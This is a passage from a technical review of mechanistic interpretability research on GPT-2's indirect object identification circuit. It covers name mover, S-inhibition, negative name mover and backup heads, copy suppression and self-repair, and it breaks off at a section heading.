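To find the terms that a name mover can read, they calculate a composition score for each. This is the same ratio as the coupling coefficient used earlier for the previous token heads. For a single term of an S-inhibition head and the QK circuit of a name mover, it simplifies to

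$$C_k = \frac{\lVert (W_{QK}^{\text{mover}})^{\top} u_k \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{mover}} \rVert_F}$$

The strength $\sigma_k$ cancels out, so the score measures how sensitive the name mover's query is to the direction $u_k$, regardless of how strongly the S-inhibition head writes along it.

The score was too noisy to identify the known connections when applied to whole heads, but it gave clear results when applied to single terms. In head 8.6, for example, one term's score with name mover 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average.

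A further test shows that the highest-scoring terms matter more than those with the largest $\sigma_k$. Head 9.9's attention to IO normally exceeds its attention to S1 by about 0.7. This gap was 0.3 when Merullo and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring term in each of the four S-inhibition heads, and 0.04 when they kept only the term with the largest $\sigma_k$.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) more broadly supports the idea that heads use few directions. On 128 IOI prompts, a small number of singular directions accounted for the attention of most heads in GPT-2.

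The main evidence that the position signal encodes "first or second" is that moving head 8.10's output along one such direction switches which name the name mover head 9.9 avoids. Random heads did not have this effect, and neither did a term of head 8.3, although it also has a high composition score with 9.9. A high composition score is therefore not enough to produce the switch.

Merullo and colleagues also patched the selected directions between pairs of minimally different IOI prompts. The patch removed 97.5% of the logit difference and flipped 35% of answers, by the measures that Makelov and colleagues used for their position directions.

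These two figures are consistent. A 97.5% decrease brings the average prompt almost exactly to a tie, so we would expect the answer to flip on a sizable minority of prompts. The gradient direction that Makelov and colleagues calculated did slightly better. Merullo and colleagues chose their directions from the weights alone, without optimizing them for this task, which makes their result more impressive.

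Their directions are also less likely to produce the interpretability illusion that Makelov and colleagues found in an MLP, because the S-inhibition heads write along them and the name mover's query is especially sensitive to them.

### Longer lists

If the signal encodes order, it might also work for lists of more than two items. Merullo and colleagues tested this with the Laundry List task. The prompt lists several objects to buy, then names all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. They used lists of 3 to 20 objects, with 250 prompts for each length. The S-inhibition heads attend strongly to the repeated objects.

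Moving one head's output along a single line could direct name mover 9.9 to the first or last object here, but not to the ones in between. Moving along three directions, one from head 7.9 and two from head 8.6, could direct 9.9 to each object in turn. A grid of points in this three-dimensional space was tested to find which object received the most attention at each point. Each position in the list had its own region, and longer lists divided the space into smaller regions. At around 9 or 10 objects, the regions began to break up.

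Setting the three directions to a suitable point for the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for lists of three. For lists of eight, it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy for lists of four. The intervention uses the position of the right answer, so it doesn't make the model better at working out which object is missing. It shows that the name mover can respond to a signal for more than two positions, and that the model often fails to produce the right signal on its own.

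The S-inhibition heads also seem to do something similar in ordinary text. In comma-separated lists, they often attend from a comma to earlier items, which may help the model avoid repeating them.

### Do the accounts conflict?

The descriptions "before or after 'and'" and "first or second" could both be correct, because the experiments behind them intervene at different points. Kissane and colleagues changed what layers 5 and 6 write at S2, while Merullo and colleagues changed what the S-inhibition heads write at END. The model could use "and" at S2 to identify which of the two names is repeated, then send the result to the name movers as "first" or "second".

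The accounts also make the same predictions on ordinary IOI prompts. All 15 templates join the two names with "and", so the second name is always the one after "and". A direction that means "avoid the second name" would have the same effect on every prompt as one that means "avoid the name after 'and'", so moving head 8.10's output along a line can't distinguish them.

Other evidence about END is mixed. The name mover keys that Kissane and colleagues identified are active on names after "and", which suggests that "and" still matters at the last step. But Merullo and colleagues could direct the name mover to either the third or the fourth item of a long list, and knowing only whether an item comes before or after "and" can't distinguish the two. The name movers can therefore use more detailed information about order, at least in lists. This doesn't show that they receive it on IOI prompts,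 because Merullo and colleagues chose the values they inserted.

I think the evidence shows that the induction layers rely mostly on "and" but leaves the form of the signal at END undecided.

A fairly simple extension of the "alongside" experiment could settle whether the induction layers encode the order of the names without "and". Kissane and colleagues' "alongside" prompts kept the names in their original order. One could add a second set with the order reversed, such as "When John alongside Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and patch from both sets at S2. If both give the same logit difference, the layers carry no information about order without "and", and the remaining 43% must come from something else. If the reversed set gives a much lower value, the layers encode order or something that changes with it, such as distance.

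The same two sets could then supply the S-inhibition heads' output at END. With ordinary "and" prompts, reversing the names lowered the logit difference so far that the wrong name got the higher logit. A similar drop with "alongside" would mean the signal at END doesn't depend on "and". If the drop appeared at END but not at S2, the duplicate token heads would be the most likely source, since they are outside the layers patched at S2. If reversing the names made no difference at END either, the side of "and" would be the better description of the signal throughout the circuit.

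The model might handle "Mary alongside John went to the store" badly just because the phrasing is unusual, so the test should also include natural sentences without "and", such as "When Mary met John at the store, John gave a drink to".

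## How name mover heads copy the name they attend to

The S-inhibition heads shift the name movers' attention from "John" to "Mary". To produce the answer, the name movers must also write "Mary" into the residual stream at the final "to" (END). Saying that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 "move" the name therefore means both that they attend to the right name (the QK circuit) and that they write whatever name they attend to (the OV circuit). Either could be true without the other. For example, a head could attend to "Mary" but write only that the person is a woman, or it could copy names perfectly but attend to "store".

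### Attention and output on IOI prompts

Wang and colleagues used path patching to identify these heads by their direct effect on the logits, so the heads' attention patterns are separate evidence. From END, the heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on IO and the rest on all other tokens, including both mentions of S.

To connect attention with output, Wang and colleagues measured how far each head's output points in the direction of a name. If $u_N$ is the unembedding vector of name $N$, and $A_j$ is the head's attention from END to position $j$, this is

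$$u_N^{\top} h = \sum_j A_j\; u_N^{\top} W_{OV}\, x_j$$

In a head that copies names, $u_N^{\top} W_{OV}\, x_j$ should be some positive number $c$ wherever $N$ occurs and close to zero elsewhere. The sum then reduces to $c$ times the total attention on $N$, so output should rise linearly with attention.

The measurements fit this fairly well. The correlation between attention to a name and output in its direction was above 0.81 (N = 500), so attention accounts for about two thirds of the variance in output. Some scatter would be normal even in a head that copies perfectly, because $c$ probably differs from name to name.

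The correlation may make the link between attention and output look stronger than it is, though. IO usually gets much more attention than S. If both names went into one calculation, the difference between them could produce a high correlation even if attention and output were unrelated for each name taken separately.

### The scaling problem

Before the unembedding, the model applies a layer norm to the whole residual stream $r$ at END, subtracting the mean and dividing by a scale $\sigma(r)$. The head's contribution to the logit of $N$ is therefore closer to $u_N^{\top} h / \sigma(r)$ than to the plain dot product in the correlation test.

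The scale is the same for both names in a prompt, so leaving it out can't change which name the head writes more strongly. But it differs between prompts, so the same dot product can correspond to a larger effect on the logits in one prompt than in another. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this and got similar correlations.

Dividing by the scale still isn't exact, because every head's output affects the scale too. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error for all of GPT-2 small's heads on ordinary text in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They compared the usual estimate, which holds the scale fixed, with the exact change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted a head's output from the final stream. On average, the two differed by 49% of the exact effect's size. In a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without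 layer norms, the difference was zero.

This doesn't mean that estimates for the name movers are off by half. If $c$ now stands for the head's output and $u$ for the direction of interest, the exact effect minus the estimate is

$$u^{\top}(r - c)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{1}{\sigma(r - c)}\right)$$

The error is proportional to what the rest of the stream contributes along $u$. That contribution can be large for a single logit, but much of it cancels in a logit difference. In an example from *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, the logits are 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John". If removing a head changed the scale by 2%, the error would be roughly 0.36 for the "Mary" logit but about 0.05 for the difference.

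The layer norm therefore makes it harder to tell how much a name mover changes the logits, but it hardly affects the evidence that the head writes the name it attends to.

### The copy score

The correlation test covers only IOI prompts and depends on where the heads happen to attend. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated what a head would write if it attended to nothing but a given name. For "Mary" and head 9.9, the steps are:

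1. Run the model on a prompt that contains "Mary" and save the residual stream at "Mary" after the first MLP.
2. Multiply this vector by the OV matrix of head 9.9. The result is what the head would write with all its attention on "Mary".
3. Apply the final layer norm and the unembedding to that result alone, which gives a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.
4. Check whether "Mary" is among the five highest-scoring tokens.

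The copy score is the share of samples that pass:

$$\text{copy score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\, t_n \in \mathrm{top}_5\left( W_U\, \mathrm{LN}(W_{OV}\, z_n) \right) \right]$$

Here $t_n$ is the name in sample $n$, $z_n$ is the saved vector, and the bracket counts 1 if the name is in the top five and 0 if not. With 1,000 samples, all three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%. (Negative name movers score high on the same test with the sign of the OV matrix reversed.)

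### Why the test starts after the first MLP

The raw embedding of "Mary" would be a simpler starting point, but it is also the direction that raises the logit of "Mary" as the next word, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding. A model that passed this vector straight to the output would tend to predict that the next word is the same as the current one.

The first MLP seems to convert each token into a different form, which later layers use instead of the raw embedding. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues tested this in *Copy Suppression* (2023) by subtracting the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP. The model's average loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so later layers don't need the raw embedding. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) found the first MLP highly important in three other tasks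 and suggested that it may act as a "further embedding". If later heads read the names from the first MLP's output, that would explain why knocking it out reverses the sign of the logit difference on IOI.

McDougall and colleagues use only the MLP's output as the token's "effective embedding", and they remove attention so that this embedding depends only on the token. Wang and colleagues use the whole residual stream after the MLP, which also includes the raw embedding, the position vector and the output of the first layer's heads.

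### What a top-five score shows

The prompts use 100 first names. If a head's output didn't depend on the name, the same five tokens would always rank highest, and at most five of the 100 names could pass. If it depended only on gender, there would be two sets of top five tokens, and at most ten names could pass. A score above 95% therefore shows that the output identifies the particular name.

This helps explain why Cao and colleagues found no component specific to "Mary" in what head 9.6 copies. The head writes information specific to each name, but it may be spread over many small components, which a ranking by individual effect would miss.

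The test leaves several other things open:

- **Margin:** "Mary" passes even if four other women's names score higher. The model also has to choose between pairs such as "Mary" and "Anna", and a top-five score doesn't show how well the head's output separates them.
- **Strength:** The layer norm rescales the result to a standard size, so a head that writes weakly can score as high as one that writes strongly.
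- **Range of names:** All the names are common and one token long, and 1,000 samples can't include more than 100 different ones.
- **Later layers:** The saved vector comes from the first layer, but the name movers read the stream nine or ten layers later. TransformerLens warns that a head moves whatever the stream contains at a position, which may have little to do with the token there.

The correlation test partly addresses the last gap because it uses the heads' actual outputs. The two tests together are more convincing than either alone.

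### Many heads can copy names

Copying may still be common even though the average score is below 20%. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) ran a similar test on every head in GPT-2 small using MAPS, a method that analyzes the weights without running the model.

| | Copy score | Name-copying test in MAPS |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Residual stream after the first MLP | Raw embedding of the name |
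| Uses the final layer norm | Yes | No |
| A name passes if it ranks | in the top five | first |
| A head counts as a copier if | no fixed cutoff | at least 15% of names pass |

MAPS applies a stricter criterion to each name but a more lenient one to each head. All three name movers meet the criterion for heads, so the finding that they copy names doesn't depend on starting the test after the first MLP.

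Another 21 heads pass, six of them backup name movers. That makes 24 of the model's 144 heads, or one in six. If those 24 had copy scores near 100% and all the others near zero, the average would be about 17%, which is compatible with the figure Wang and colleagues report. On IOI prompts, the name movers differ from the other heads mainly in that they attend to IO at the right moment.

Head 8.11, for example, copies names but is outside the circuit. Based on its weights, it ranks the input name first for 88% of names. When Elhelo and Geva ran the model on "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head's output ranked that name first for only 23% of names. When the prompt first paired other names with themselves, as in "John->John", the share rose to 92%. The OV circuit was the same in both cases, so the difference must come mostly from where the head attended.

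### Copying other words

The copy score test includes only names, so a high score doesn't show that a head copies only names. Head 8.11 also copies letters. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) identifies it as a "letter mover", which attends to the capital letter of a word and helps predict that letter in an acronym. The evidence includes the same kind of OV calculation, with capital letters in place of names.

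The name movers aren't specialized either. Elhelo and Geva tested for 20 relations between words, such as country to capital, and report that each name mover implements many of them. Their threshold is low, since for most relations the target word only has to be in the top ten for 15% of pairs. A head that copies "France" could also raise the scores of related words such as "Paris", so some of these relations may be side effects of copying.

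Many heads may still copy names more reliably than other words. In GPT-2 XL, the largest model of the family, 71 heads passed the test for names and 35 passed it for ordinary words such as "walk" and "water". The best head ranked the input first for 92% of names but only 52% of ordinary words. The name movers of GPT-2 small could differ, though. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) report in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that in GPT-2 medium, heads that copy names on IOI prompts also copy colors in another task.

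### The difference from an induction head

Induction heads copy tokens too, so the OV circuit can't distinguish the two classes. The difference is in how they choose what to copy.

In the example sentence, the last token, "to", also occurs earlier, in "went to the store". An induction head at END would match that earlier "to", attend to the next word, "the", and make "the" more likely. A name mover instead attends to "Mary", which doesn't follow an earlier "to". In the TransformerLens example, which has almost the same wording, "the" is the second most likely next token at 4.7%, behind "Mary" at 70%. Induction may not be the reason, since "the" often follows "to" in English.

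Name movers also don't match identical tokens the way duplicate token heads do. McDougall and colleagues tested this by using one token as the query and ranking every token in the vocabulary as a key. In a head that matches identical tokens, the query token should rank at or near the top. For the name movers, the best median rank was 561 across all the versions of the embeddings they tried. Duplicate token heads such as 3.0 did much better, which is also some of the evidence for a "collision detector" that Wang and colleagues had left for later. But the test can't distinguish name movers from induction heads, because an induction head's match depends on what a previous token head has written.

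On repeated random tokens, most name movers act like induction heads, writing in the direction of the token that followed the current token's first occurrence. Few random tokens are names, so this is further evidence that the name movers' OV circuits copy more than names.

### Why the choice of name lies in the query

A model could also solve IOI by copying both names to END and then using an MLP to delete "John". To check for this, a TransformerLens analysis split the logit difference on eight prompts into each layer's direct contribution. Only the attention layers mattered, and nearly all of the improvement came from layer 9, where heads 9.6 and 9.9 contributed most. So the model seems to select the name before copying it.

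A name mover can't make that selection by counting names, because its output depends only on the total attention to each name. If the residual streams at both mentions of "John" are similar, attention of 0.3 on each has about the same effect as 0.6 on one. With equal attention on all three name tokens, the head would write roughly twice as much "John" as "Mary".

When Wang and colleagues invert both S-inhibition signals, the name movers attend to S1 and copy "John". This is the best evidence that the query determines which name they attend to.

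That patch changes the residual stream only at END, so the keys and values at the names stay the same and only the queries can have redirected the attention. This is stronger evidence of copying than the correlation, because the experiment changes where the heads attend but not the values at the names.

The keys still matter, because the query can only select between names whose keys differ. Wang and colleagues assumed that the key at IO holds little information specific to the task, and they didn't path-patch the name movers' keys. Kissane and colleagues found key features for names after "and", which the query can use to tell the names apart. These features don't indicate which name to choose, since they are the same whichever name the sentence goes on to repeat.

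## What negative name mover heads do

The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names as the name movers do, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to, usually the correct one.

Wang and colleagues found the two negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, in the same experiment as the name movers. Patching the direct path from either head to the logits raised the logit difference considerably. To check what the two heads write, they repeated the copy score test with the OV matrix negated, so that a name passes if the head strongly suppresses it. The two heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

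Removing both heads from the isolated circuit raises its logit difference from about 3.10 to 4.07. This makes "Mary" about 59 times as likely as "John", up from about 22 times.

A search for components that help with the task will miss negative name mover heads, and the resulting circuit can still match the model's score. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit with no negative or backup name movers and fewer detectors. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while that of their 26-head circuit was 0.46 too low. Leaving out negative heads raises the logit difference, which can offset the drop from leaving out helpful heads.

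### Why training might keep them

Training reduces the average loss over a huge amount of text, so it can keep a head that does harm on IOI prompts. McDougall and colleagues found that, on web text, the direct effect of head 10.7 makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better, and that most heads in layers 9 to 11 make more than a quarter of predictions worse. The harm on IOI prompts therefore needs less explanation than what the model gains from 10.7 on other text.

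Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative heads might help the model hedge against confident mistakes. The loss on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that only two words are possible and the model's favorite is right 90% of the time. If the model gives its favorite a probability of 99%, the loss is 0.01 when it is right and 4.61 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.47. If it gives a probability of 90% instead, the losses are 0.11 and 2.30, and the average falls to 0.33. A head that lowers the model's confidence can therefore reduce the average loss even though it slightly increases the loss most of the time.

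On IOI prompts there is little need to hedge, at least between the two names. The model's mean logit difference corresponds to a probability of about 97% for the right name over the wrong one, and the model prefers the right name on slightly more than 97% of prompts. If negative name mover heads are useful for hedging, the benefit must come on other text. Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads hedge but did not test the idea.

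### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues studied how head 10.7 behaves on text in general. They call its main function copy suppression, and it has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the context. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love" again.
2. At "and", head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love", because its query matches the token that the model is currently predicting.
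3. The head's OV circuit lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

On IOI prompts, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 copy "Mary" to END in layer 9, before head 10.7 computes its query in layer 10. Head 10.7 then attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. It does the same thing as in the proverb, except that here the copied word is correct.

The same mechanism explains why the negative heads lower the logit of the correct next token when a random sequence repeats, as Wang and colleagues had noticed. Induction heads predict that token by copying it from the first half, and the negative heads suppress this prediction. Head 10.7 had the highest suppression score of any head in GPT-2 small on both IOI prompts and repeated random tokens.

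To find out how common this is in ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that 10.7 improves most, which account for half of its total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if one token from the context met three conditions:

- It was among the model's ten most likely predictions at the head's input. (They obtained these by applying the unembedding to the residual stream at that point, a method called the logit lens.)
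- It was one of the two tokens to which the head attended most.
- It was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Eighty percent of the sampled cases met all three. In one of them, the text mentions "Adobe users" and later repeats "Adobe". The head then lowers the logit of a third "Adobe", which makes the correct next word, "passwords", more likely.

### Evidence from the weights

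The second and third steps make predictions about the head's QK and OV circuits, which McDougall and colleagues tested for every token in the vocabulary. Let $u_t$ be the unembedding vector of token $t$, and let $m_s$ be the first MLP's output for token $s$, the form in which later layers seem to read a token. If the head attends only to $s$, it changes the logit of $t$ by

$$u_t^{\top}\, W_{OV}\, m_s$$

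ignoring the final layer norm. Copy suppression requires this number to be strongly negative when $t$ and $s$ are the same token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself is among the ten that the head would suppress most, and for 98.86% it is in the bottom 5% of the vocabulary. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the".

The head behaves similarly on real text. When it put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time. Often the most suppressed token was instead a closely related one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". McDougall and colleagues therefore suspect that the head suppresses a small family of related words rather than a single token.

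For the QK circuit, the relevant score is

$$u_t^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, m_s$$

This is the attention score between a position where the model predicts $t$ and a position that holds $s$. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match for a predicted token is the token itself.

McDougall and colleagues also checked whether the head just looks for another copy of the current token, as a duplicate token head does. Such a head might pass the previous test because $u_t$ is also the raw embedding of $t$ in GPT-2 small. When they replaced $u_t$ with $m_t$ in the query, the match became much worse. This is good evidence that the head responds to the token the model predicts and not to the token at its own position.

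### How much of the head this explains

The weight tests show that 10.7 can suppress copies, but it might also do other things. To measure this, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head's direct effect on the output except copy suppression. For each position in a text, they did the following:

1. They split the head's output into the parts that come from each earlier token.
2. They kept the parts from the 5% of those tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages.
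3. From each part they kept, they removed everything except its effect of lowering that token's own logit.

They then compared the model's predictions with those of the unmodified model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head removed}}}$$

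where each $\overline{D}$ is an average divergence over web text. The result was 76.9%. Restricting only which tokens the head can act on gives 95.2%, while restricting only what it writes gives 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part is in the output. In the 1% of cases where removing the head matters most, copy suppression explains 88.1%.

The figure depends on the measure, though. The share is 82% for the average change in loss, but only 45% for the average size of the change, regardless of direction. Head 10.7 has the highest score of all, but 50% would not be an impressive result on this test, because each restriction on its own preserves more than half of the effect of many other late heads.

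A more important limitation is that the test keeps the head's own attention weights. It restricts which tokens the head can act on, but doesn't predict how strongly the head attends to them. In a stricter version, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention to each token using only how strongly the model was predicting it, which preserved just 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. Copy suppression therefore describes what the head does to a token much better than it describes how much attention the token gets.

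### What the negative heads read on IOI prompts

If heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" because the name movers predict it, they should lose that preference without the name movers' output. McDougall and colleagues replaced this part of the two heads' input with activations from prompts with three different names. Head 10.7 then attended to IO only 0.08 more than to S1, and head 11.10 only 0.0006 more.

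Negative name mover heads read more of the name movers' output than the direction that raises the logit of "Mary". When McDougall and colleagues split that output into a part along this direction and a part perpendicular to it, the perpendicular part contributed slightly more to 10.7's preference for IO. It is unknown what the perpendicular part represents.

The S-inhibition heads may also influence the negative heads without going through the name movers. Cao and colleagues found that output components of S-inhibition head 8.6 feed the queries of both the name movers and the negative name movers. But this connection can't contribute much to the preference for "Mary", because that preference almost vanished when only the name movers' output changed. The connection could still affect how much the negative heads attend to names in general.

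A head that suppresses copies should also respond in proportion to the strength of the copy. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this by changing the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps. They used pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged. At $\lambda = 1$ the name movers have their normal output, at $\lambda = -1$ they have their output from the other prompt, and at $\lambda = 0$ they are halfway between and favor neither name. At each step they measured a later head's contribution $E$ to the logit difference and fitted a straight line:

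$$E(\lambda) = E_0 + \gamma \lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma$ means that the head opposes whatever the name movers write. For head 10.7 the slope was −0.886, seven times as steep as for any other head. Its line isn't a perfect fit: of 40 further measurements used to check the fitted lines, only two missed by more than two standard errors, and both were for 10.7. But the head's response is clearly gradual, and it is already present when the name movers work normally.

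The weights also suggest that the name movers act through the queries. Among ten heads in layers 10 and 11, those whose queries were more strongly coupled to the name movers' output tended to have steeper slopes (a rank correlation of 0.82). Steepness did not correlate with coupling to the heads' keys or values.

Head 11.10's response did not follow a line when Ahmad and colleagues changed only the name movers' output. When they also changed 10.7's output, the response became almost straight, with a slope of about −0.27. So 11.10 seems to read the name movers largely through 10.7. This makes sense because once 10.7 has lowered the logit of "Mary", 11.10 has less of a prediction left to suppress.

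The name movers and the negative heads are therefore hard to study separately. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) removed groups of heads in different combinations and ranked the interaction between these two classes highest of those it measured on IOI. Removing the name movers also removes most of the negative heads' suppression, which is one reason the logit difference falls so little.

Wang and colleagues observed that head 10.7 even raises the logit difference slightly after such a knockout. This can happen while the head still suppresses the names it attends to. If it attends about equally to "Mary" and the first "John", a little attention to the second "John" is enough for it to suppress "John" more than "Mary".

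### Hedging or correcting bad copies

Hedging is a possible benefit of these heads, and copy suppression is a mechanism that could produce it. There is some evidence that head 10.7 does hedge. On web text, it stands out among all heads for spreading probability over more tokens, while most heads concentrate it. McDougall and colleagues also report that 10.7 makes the model less overconfident. (They write in one sentence that removing the head makes the model underconfident, but this is probably a slip, since it would imply the opposite effect.) Head 11.10 has similar effects, as does 8.10, an S-inhibition head on IOI prompts.

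The main alternative to hedging is that negative heads might form to correct excessive copying. Many words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so early heads might learn to copy them too readily. In "All's fair in love and", for example, copying "love" is wrong. Suppressing it would help even if the model had given it a probability of only 30%, whereas hedging matters most when a prediction is close to certain.

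A third theory is that the negative heads counteract the model's tendency to repeat the current token, which arises because the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. This can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in the Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

Of the three, correcting bad copies seems to fit the mechanism best, because head 10.7 acts against tokens that occur in the context, whereas a model can be overconfident about any word. The evidence doesn't rule out hedging, though, since GPT-2 small might be overconfident most often about copied words. To decide, McDougall and colleagues suggest checking whether the wrong token had a probability near 1 in the predictions that the head improves most, and whether negative heads appear at the same time in training as heads that copy. They also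 point out that a head may form for one reason and later be useful for another.

### A negative head that helps

Lowering a name's logit can help on IOI. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model of the same family, Merullo and colleagues found a negative head, 19.1, that attends to the second mention of the subject (S2) and lowers the subject's logit. This raises the logit difference, and by their measurements 19.1 contributes more to it than any other head. Hedging can't explain this behavior, because the head makes the model more confident in the right name.

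Copy suppression doesn't seem to explain head 19.1 either. Several of the model's most important name movers are in layers 14 to 18, so by layer 19 the model should already favor the IO name, and a head like 10.7 would attend to that name. Head 19.1 attends to the subject instead. Its queries depend mainly on heads 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, while the name movers' queries depend on inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13. So head 19.1 seems to resemble 10.7 in its OV circuit but not in what determines where it attends.

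GPT-2 medium probably also has copy suppression heads. McDougall and colleagues ran their QK test on all of its heads, and the two that stood out were among the three that most strongly reduce support for the right answer on IOI. Head 19.1 increases support for the right answer, so it is presumably not one of them. The two papers don't quite agree on which heads matter, since Merullo and colleagues list 19.1 as the only active negative head in the circuit.

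Merullo and colleagues also examined head 19.1 on a task where GPT-2 medium must give the color of one of three objects described in the prompt. The model always outputs one of the three colors, but it outputs the right one only 49.6% of the time. Head 19.1 does very little on this task, with most of its attention on the first token of the prompt and usually less than 5% on the colors. When the researchers split its attention equally between the two wrong colors, accuracy rose to 78.1%.

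The experiment shows that head 19.1 can suppress colors as well as names, and that it needs only the right attention pattern to be useful on a second task. But setting that pattern required knowing the right answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could direct the head this way by itself.

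## Whether backup name mover heads are a class of their own

Wang and colleagues found the backup name mover heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They knocked out heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together. They expected this to leave the model with little means of writing "Mary", but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then searched the damaged model for heads that directly affect the logits. Heads that had raised the logit difference only slightly before the knockout now contributed the most to it, and the negative name movers reduced it less. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, although the term doesn't imply that the model detects any damage.

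### Eight heads, four kinds of behavior

The eight heads that passed the 2% threshold after the knockout don't behave alike in the intact model:

| Heads | Attention from END | What they write |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | mostly IO, like a name mover | the IO name |
| 10.2, 11.9 | IO and S1 about equally | both names |
| 11.2 | more to S1 than to IO | mostly the S name |
| 9.7 | S2 | the reverse of the S name |

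Only half of the class resembles the name movers. Head 11.2 favors the wrong name before the knockout, so it probably helps afterwards only because its attention shifts. The paper also gives conflicting descriptions of head 9.7. In the main text, the head copies the subject's name from S2, which would lower the logit difference, but in the appendix it writes negatively, which would raise the difference.

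Wang and colleagues report that the exact choice of backup heads hardly changes how the circuit behaves, which may be why published lists differ. *Mechanistic Tomography* uses the same eight heads as Wang and colleagues, including 9.0. Yamagiwa and colleagues place head 11.3 in one of the IOI classes, presumably the backup name movers, though Wang and colleagues don't list it. Ahmad and colleagues count head 11.6 as a backup name mover and attribute the label to Wang and colleagues, whose list doesn't include it either.

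Two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't be backups in the strict sense. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and one layer before name mover 10.0, so they receive no input from any of the three. Knocking out those name movers therefore can't change the output of 9.0 or 9.7. It can still change their measured effect on the logits, because that effect also passes through later MLPs and the final layer norm.

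*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) looks for backup behavior in another way, by calculating two versions of each head's patching effect, whose difference reflects interactions with the rest of the model. The difference has the sign expected of a backup in five of the eight heads: head 10.2 and the four that resemble name movers. But the sign doesn't predict which heads respond when the name movers are removed. Head 9.0, for example, has the expected sign even though its output can't depend on the name movers.

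### The dropout hypothesis

Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that sets random activations to zero at each step. A model trained this way has to work with parts missing, so it might learn to keep spare components.

Dropout is unlikely to be a general explanation for self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair in several Pythia models, which McDougall and colleagues note were trained without dropout. Dropout could still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2 small.

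The model doesn't compensate for the loss of the S-inhibition heads or the detectors, at least when a whole class is missing. If dropout had made it robust to the loss of any component, we would expect it to compensate for these losses too. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression that the model doesn't self-repair after losing previous token heads or induction heads.

### Less suppression after the knockout

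Part of the compensation comes from the negative name movers, which have less to suppress once the name movers stop writing "Mary".

McDougall and colleagues estimated how much of the self-repair this explains. They measured each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before the knockout ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$). The head's share of the self-repair is then

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

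By this measure, a head that goes from −1.0 to −0.2 repairs as much as one that goes from 0.1 to 0.9. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39% of the repair.

*Mechanistic Tomography* gives an idea of how much the negative heads mask the effect of removing the name movers. Knocking out only the two negative heads raised the logit difference by 2.27, while knocking out the negative heads and the name movers together raised it by 0.14. So once the negative heads are gone, removing the name movers lowers the logit difference by about 2.13. With the negative heads in place, Wang and colleagues measured a drop of only 5%, or about 0.2. The comparison is rough because the prompts and the replacement averages differ, but it suggests that the model depends on its name movers much more than the original knockout implied.

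The remaining 61% of the self-repair needs another explanation. McDougall and colleagues tested how the name movers influence the attention of later heads, using only the weights and 141 names. If a name mover copies name $a$, it changes a later head's attention score for name $b$ by

$$\left(W_{OV}^{\text{mover}}\, m_a\right)^{\top} W_{QK}\, m_b$$

where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the first MLP's outputs for the two names. For each copied name, they ranked all 141 names by this score and checked where the copied name itself came. It ranked high in the negative heads and low in the backup heads. A backup head therefore attends less to a name that the name movers have copied. Without the name movers, it attends to that name more and copies more of it.

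This might also explain head 11.2. If the name movers' output keeps the head from attending to "Mary", it would attend to "John" instead, and knocking out the name movers would restore its attention to "Mary".

The name movers must write something that matters to the backup heads besides the direction that raises the logit of "Mary", but nobody has identified it. The negative heads use this direction. When McDougall and colleagues removed it from the change in the backup heads' queries, most of the backup heads responded much as before. Adding more of the direction to their queries didn't reliably reduce their attention to "Mary" either.

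### Rescaling and opposing neurons

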